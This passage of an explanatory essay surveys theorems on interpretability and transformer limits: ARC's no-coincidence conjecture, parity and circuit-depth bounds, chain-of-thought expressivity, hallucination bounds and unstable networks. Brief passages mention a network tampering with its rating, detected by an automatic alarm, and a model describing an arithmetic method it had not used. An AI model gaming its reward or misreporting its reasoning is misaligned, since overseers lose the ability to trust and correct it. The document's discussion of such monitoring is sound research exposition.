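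Even if every step were right, the contradiction would show only that the rules fail to capture some abilities, not that they fail to capture all the valuable ones. Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot explain itself. But the theorem limits which statements a formal system can prove. It does not stop a system from containing a full description of itself. For example, programmers can write programs that print their own source code.

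Cheng compares this argument to Stephen Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell, its right neighbour or both are black, and takes its left neighbour's colour otherwise. The rule fits in one sentence, yet nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting the pattern after a million steps.

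Irreducibility is therefore a different obstacle from high Kolmogorov complexity. Rule 30 takes a long time to run even though the rule itself is short. A telephone directory needs a long description, but looking up a number is quick. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem ignores running time. According to Cheng, Wolfram argues that forcing machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using the power of irreducible processes. This too is an argument rather than a theorem, and it would need evidence that trained networks get their abilities from such processes. The modular addition network does not, since (a + b) % 113 predicts its answers with far less computation than running the network.

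### The no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, hope for almost the opposite. They start from an informal principle in mathematics that what looks like an outrageous coincidence usually has a reason. If a network has a property that a random network would almost never have, they expect there to be a reason that a computer can check.

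ARC made this precise for reversible circuits in a 2025 post, *A computational no-coincidence principle*. These circuits are built from small logic gates and never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output that does too. One would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 10^445. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V that reads a circuit C and a string π, runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size) and satisfies two requirements:

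- For every circuit C that has the property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such string exists.

The string π is the explanation for the coincidence. It does not have to be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. This matters because most computer scientists believe that properties like P do not always have short proofs. The conjecture is also compatible with the NP-hardness results, which make a good explanation hard to find but do not show that none exists.

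ARC hopes that π can be a *heuristic argument*, which improves an estimate without proving anything. Suppose each of two neurons is active on half of all inputs. Without further information, a reasonable estimate is that both are active at the same time on ½ × ½ = ¼ of inputs. If an argument then shows that the second neuron is active only when the first is not, the estimate falls to zero. The method assumes independence until an argument shows how things are connected, and later arguments can change the estimate again.

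Heuristic arguments would help with the small leftover errors that weakened the shorter compact proofs of Gross and colleagues. A proof has to assume the worst about these errors, but a heuristic argument can assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel. Only a surprising failure to cancel would then need an explanation.

The conjecture is unproven, but no one is likely to refute it soon. A refutation would also prove that NP and coNP are different, which is a famous open problem. This is because if NP and coNP were the same class, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, and V could check that proof.

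*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) moves the question from circuits to neural networks. To call a property a coincidence, one has to know how random networks normally behave. The paper shows that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only after subtracting a constant. The paper proposes these networks as a setting for testing the conjecture, but does not yet provide evidence for or against it.

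Even if the conjecture is true, the reasons may be useless to a human reader. A polynomial length limit allows π to be as long as the square of the circuit's size, which is 10^18 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. So the conjecture could be true of models that have no explanation short enough to read. The conjecture is also only about whether π exists, and finding it could be as hard as factoring a large number.

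*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests getting round both problems by using gradient descent to learn the argument in parallel with the network. Suppose a network gets high scores from a program that rates its answers. Gradient descent would also train a set of quantities calculated from the weights, so that a heuristic estimate based on them correctly predicts the high average score. When the network later gets a high score on a new input, a computer could check whether the same argument accounts for it. If it does not, the network may be getting the score in an unusual way, such as by tampering with the rating, and the computer could raise an alarm without anyone reading the argument.

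## Proven limits on what transformers can compute, and what they have bounded

The theorems about explanations limit what people can learn about a network, which is a separate matter from the limits other theorems place on what the network can do. Engineers completely understand a pocket calculator, which can do very little, but a far more capable machine could be just as easy to understand.

A limit on what a network can compute can still help explain it, by ruling out some of the algorithms it might be using. Suppose a transformer with 50 layers reads 1,000 symbols and, in a single pass, correctly reports whether the number of 1s is odd. It can't be keeping a running total that moves from each symbol to the next, because that would take 999 moves in a row. Information moves between positions only in the attention layers, so a single pass allows at most 50. A researcher can therefore rule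 out this method before looking at any weights.

### Parity in a single pass

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It is awkward for a transformer because changing any one symbol changes the answer.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, for long strings. With hard attention, each head looks only at the position with the highest score. In any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the bits so that they capture most of the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and heads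 but nothing about numerical precision.

Hahn's result is weaker for soft attention, which language models use and which averages over many positions. Changing one of the n symbols in the input changes the final activations by at most a constant divided by n. The model's confidence therefore falls towards chance as the input grows, although its answers could all still be right. Hahn explains that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

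Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly for strings of any length. For the string 10110, the first attention layer averages all the symbols at once, without keeping a running total. The average is proportional to the count of 1s. The MLP layer uses this average to mark position 3, because there are three 1s. In the second attention layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. Comparing the two shows that the mark is on an odd position, so the count is odd.

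Hahn's prediction about confidence also held. With its free constant set to 1, Chiang and Cholak's formula gives a 999-symbol string with an odd number of 1s a probability of about 0.5000004 of being odd. The rescaling steps in ordinary transformers can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1. But when Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers on parity, the networks did not learn it, even though suitable weights exist.

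### The limits of shallow circuits

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a more general limit, assuming a fixed number of layers and roughly log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, similar to the 16 or 32 bits that real networks use.

Under these assumptions, a circuit of threshold gates can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of n, but the circuit's depth stays the same for every input length. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. A weaker class, AC⁰, allows only AND, OR and NOT gates, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that it does not contain parity.

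Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey how the limit depends on the assumptions:

| Attention | Precision | Upper limit for one pass | Parity of long strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (one position per head) | Any | AC⁰ | Impossible |
| Soft | Fixed number of bits | AC⁰ | Impossible |
| Soft | About log n bits | TC⁰ | Possible |

Whether soft-attention transformers can compute parity depends on how we model rounding. Real networks have a fixed number of bits, so they must fail at parity on long enough inputs, but the theorem does not give the length at which they start to fail.

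Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that a single transformer pass could not solve exactly for all large inputs, including systems of linear equations. This result holds only if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller. Even if the result holds, a single pass may solve these problems easily for short inputs.

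The limit arises because transformers are designed to process all positions in parallel. This makes them practical to train on huge amounts of text but leaves room for few sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. They also suggest threshold circuits as a standard form for the mechanisms researchers extract from transformers, which would exclude any explanation that needs a deeper circuit. They did not convert an actual transformer into a threshold circuit.

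### Looking up one fact to find another

These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a result about function composition that gives specific numbers. Function composition means applying one lookup to the result of another. For example, a prompt might list the mothers of n people and the towns where n mothers were born, then ask where John's mother was born.

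A single attention layer cannot answer every such question if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head returns, and p is the number of bits in each. The right-hand side is the length of a complete list of n towns. The left-hand side is the most that the layer can pass on about that list. Each head contributes d numbers for its weighted sum and one for the total weight. The layer can't simply pick out the right town, because the position where the answer must appear does not yet hold the name of John's mother.

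With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can pass on 66,048 bits. A list of 10,000 towns takes about 133,000 bits, so many different lists produce the same message. Peng and colleagues' formula implies that the layer will be wrong at least 17% of the time on randomly chosen lists and questions.

Two layers could do the lookups in sequence. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one pass, although it took those facts from its weights instead of the prompt. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument by treating each attention layer as one round of messages. It proves that a longer chain of lookups is hard for a given number of layers, so this kind of limit rises with depth.

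### Written steps as extra computation

None of these limits covers a model that reads its own output, a case Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude. Most modern language models do this by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Parity becomes easy this way. After each symbol of 10110, the model writes 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even:

| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
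|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last number is 1, so the count is odd. Each step needs only the previous total and the next symbol, however long the string is. The model also runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so a model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer writing T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, if T is polynomial in the input length. In one experiment, on a task with five possible answers, models that wrote no intermediate steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing.

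In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. These transformers can't solve problems outside P, because each pass takes polynomial time, and so do polynomially many passes. They can solve every problem in P because they can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time.

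The transformer has no tape, so it records what the machine does at each step. It adds up the machine's past moves to find which cell the machine is at now. After two moves right and one left, for example, the machine is one cell to the right of where it started. To get that cell's contents, the transformer looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

The number of written steps matters, as Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey shows. The exact assumptions about attention differ from row to row, but precision is about log n bits throughout:

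| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About n | Nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

The undecidability results about programs start to apply in the last row. The theorem about P proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Using it can also take a lot of computation. An input of n = 1,000 tokens might need n² = 1 million written tokens, or n³ = 1 billion, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect so many passes through a large model to be impractical.

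These limits also help people understand models. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, a model that solves it without outside tools must carry some intermediate results through its text. Readers then have some of the material the model used, although it could be in a form that people can't decode. This guarantee doesn't cover problems that a model can solve in one pass. Haiku could add 36 and 59 that way, so it could get the right answer while describing a method it had not used.

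Developers could also get extra steps without readable text by having a transformer run the same layers repeatedly on its activations. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such transformers can carry out every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in as many repetitions as the chain has steps. Researchers would then have to recover the intermediate results from activations.

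### Must language models make things up?

Other theorems concern hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the best-known one. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises it as showing that a calibrated model's hallucination rate must be at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appeared only once, a calibrated model would get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

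The theorem applies to models whose probabilities match text in which people state facts. People seldom write that they do not know a stranger's birthday, so a model that has learned to decline such questions no longer matches that text, and the bound no longer applies to it. The theorem therefore does not show that every language model must make things up, since a program that always answers "I don't know" never states a false birthday.

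A later paper by Kalai and colleagues connects generating valid answers with telling them apart from errors. According to Karpowicz, it shows that the usual objectives of pretraining, the main stage of training on text, lead to errors when the facts are complex, the model fits them poorly or there are too few examples. This limit applies to pretraining, and a later stage can still teach the model to decline to answer.

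Karpowicz's own theorems treat the parts of a model as sources that compete to influence its answer. When the parts contest a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can simultaneously report their knowledge truthfully, avoid adding confidence the parts did not supply, keep every relevant part involved, and give the best possible answer.

The extra confidence comes from how a transformer combines its parts' scores. Suppose two parts each give an answer odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The transformer adds their scores, which multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. That is too confident if both parts used the same evidence, but correct if their evidence was independent. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on how the model is divided into parts and what counts as each part's contribution. Karpowicz acknowledges this, and also that the theorem does not prove that any answer must be false.

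In Karpowicz's example, a user asks how trade talks between two countries ended, and the model lacks that information. It could answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it has no information about the result. This answer is truthful and uses the information the model has, though the user may find it less satisfying than an invented outcome. The theorem describes a trade-off between such qualities, and a developer who cares most about avoiding false statements can accept the less satisfying answer.

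### Stable networks that exist but are hard to find

Chiang and Cholak's parity network exists, but their training runs did not produce it. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Hansen proved that some image reconstruction problems have good networks that no algorithm can find. Hansen and other colleagues have since extended this work to classification.

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) construct classification problems for which, given enough data, every ReLU network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that a very small change to an input can change the answer. The same tiny change to at most two of the input numbers makes an otherwise successful network misclassify many examples. A stable and accurate network exists for the same data, but its size has to depend on the data, so no training method can produce it from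 a network of fixed size.

The theorem needs a lot of data. The required number of examples, leaving out an unspecified constant, is at least

[(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) … ]^(3/2)

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. One hidden layer of 100 neurons gives about 1,000 examples, while ten such layers give about 10³⁰. No dataset is anywhere near that large, so the theorem is a poor explanation for the instability of deep networks in use. Bastounis and colleagues also don't claim that the problem is unsolvable. They conclude that solving it would require a change of method, such as letting the size of the network vary.

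Their second theorem shows that some near-optimal networks exist for standard training problems, but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute them with a probability greater than ½.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) show in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* how much such results can depend on real numbers with unlimited precision. In their framework, an algorithm receives a real number as a sequence of increasingly accurate approximations. If these run 0.0, 0.00, 0.000 and so on, the algorithm can never be certain that the number is exactly zero. Any algorithm that stops can therefore be wrong when zero and slightly larger numbers require different answers.

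Boche and colleagues prove that no general method can learn every real-valued network exactly from data. They also prove that this limit can disappear if an approximate network is good enough, and that it does not apply when values come from a finite set, as they do in every network on a real computer. But no algorithm can always tell whether a problem rounded to such values still faithfully represents the original.

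### Theorems and the benchmark record

People have sometimes taken a failure of current models as evidence of a mathematical limit. Peng and colleagues cited experiments from 2023 in which transformers did badly at multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles, and got worse quickly as the number of dependent steps increased. They thought complexity theory explained much of this. They proved that, under a widely believed conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate every arithmetic circuit in one pass. Multiplication can be written as such a circuit.

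But multiplication is an easy special case, known for decades to be in TC⁰, so the single-pass limit never excluded it. Writing out the steps makes it easier still. The school method for two 20-digit numbers needs 400 single-digit products and some additions, which a model can write down one at a time. The 2023 failures were evidence about what those models had learned, and no theorem implied that later models would fail too.

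Scores on mathematics benchmarks have risen much faster than one would expect if models faced a mathematical barrier. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, even the best models solved very few of them, but scores have risen a great deal since then. The benchmark does not test whether a model can multiply long numbers in one pass.

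This progress is consistent with the theorems. The single-pass results apply to arbitrarily long inputs and models that do not read their own output, while a benchmark has a fixed number of finite problems and a model can write many pages on each. The hallucination theorems limit how certain kinds of model handle facts they can't know, and solving a mathematics problem does not require such facts.

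There is also little sign that any of the theorems has stopped progress in practice. The single-pass limits probably still restrict what a model can do before it writes its first token. Developers have got round this by letting models write more, which takes more time and computing power. Instability has lasted longer, and Bastounis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it remained unsolved despite a vast literature. But their theorem applies only with far more data than anyone has for a deep network, so it can't explain why instability has lasted.

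The main limit left for models that write long chains of thought applies to every computer. If P and NP are different, polynomially many steps are not enough to solve every satisfiability problem, even for a program that people understand completely.
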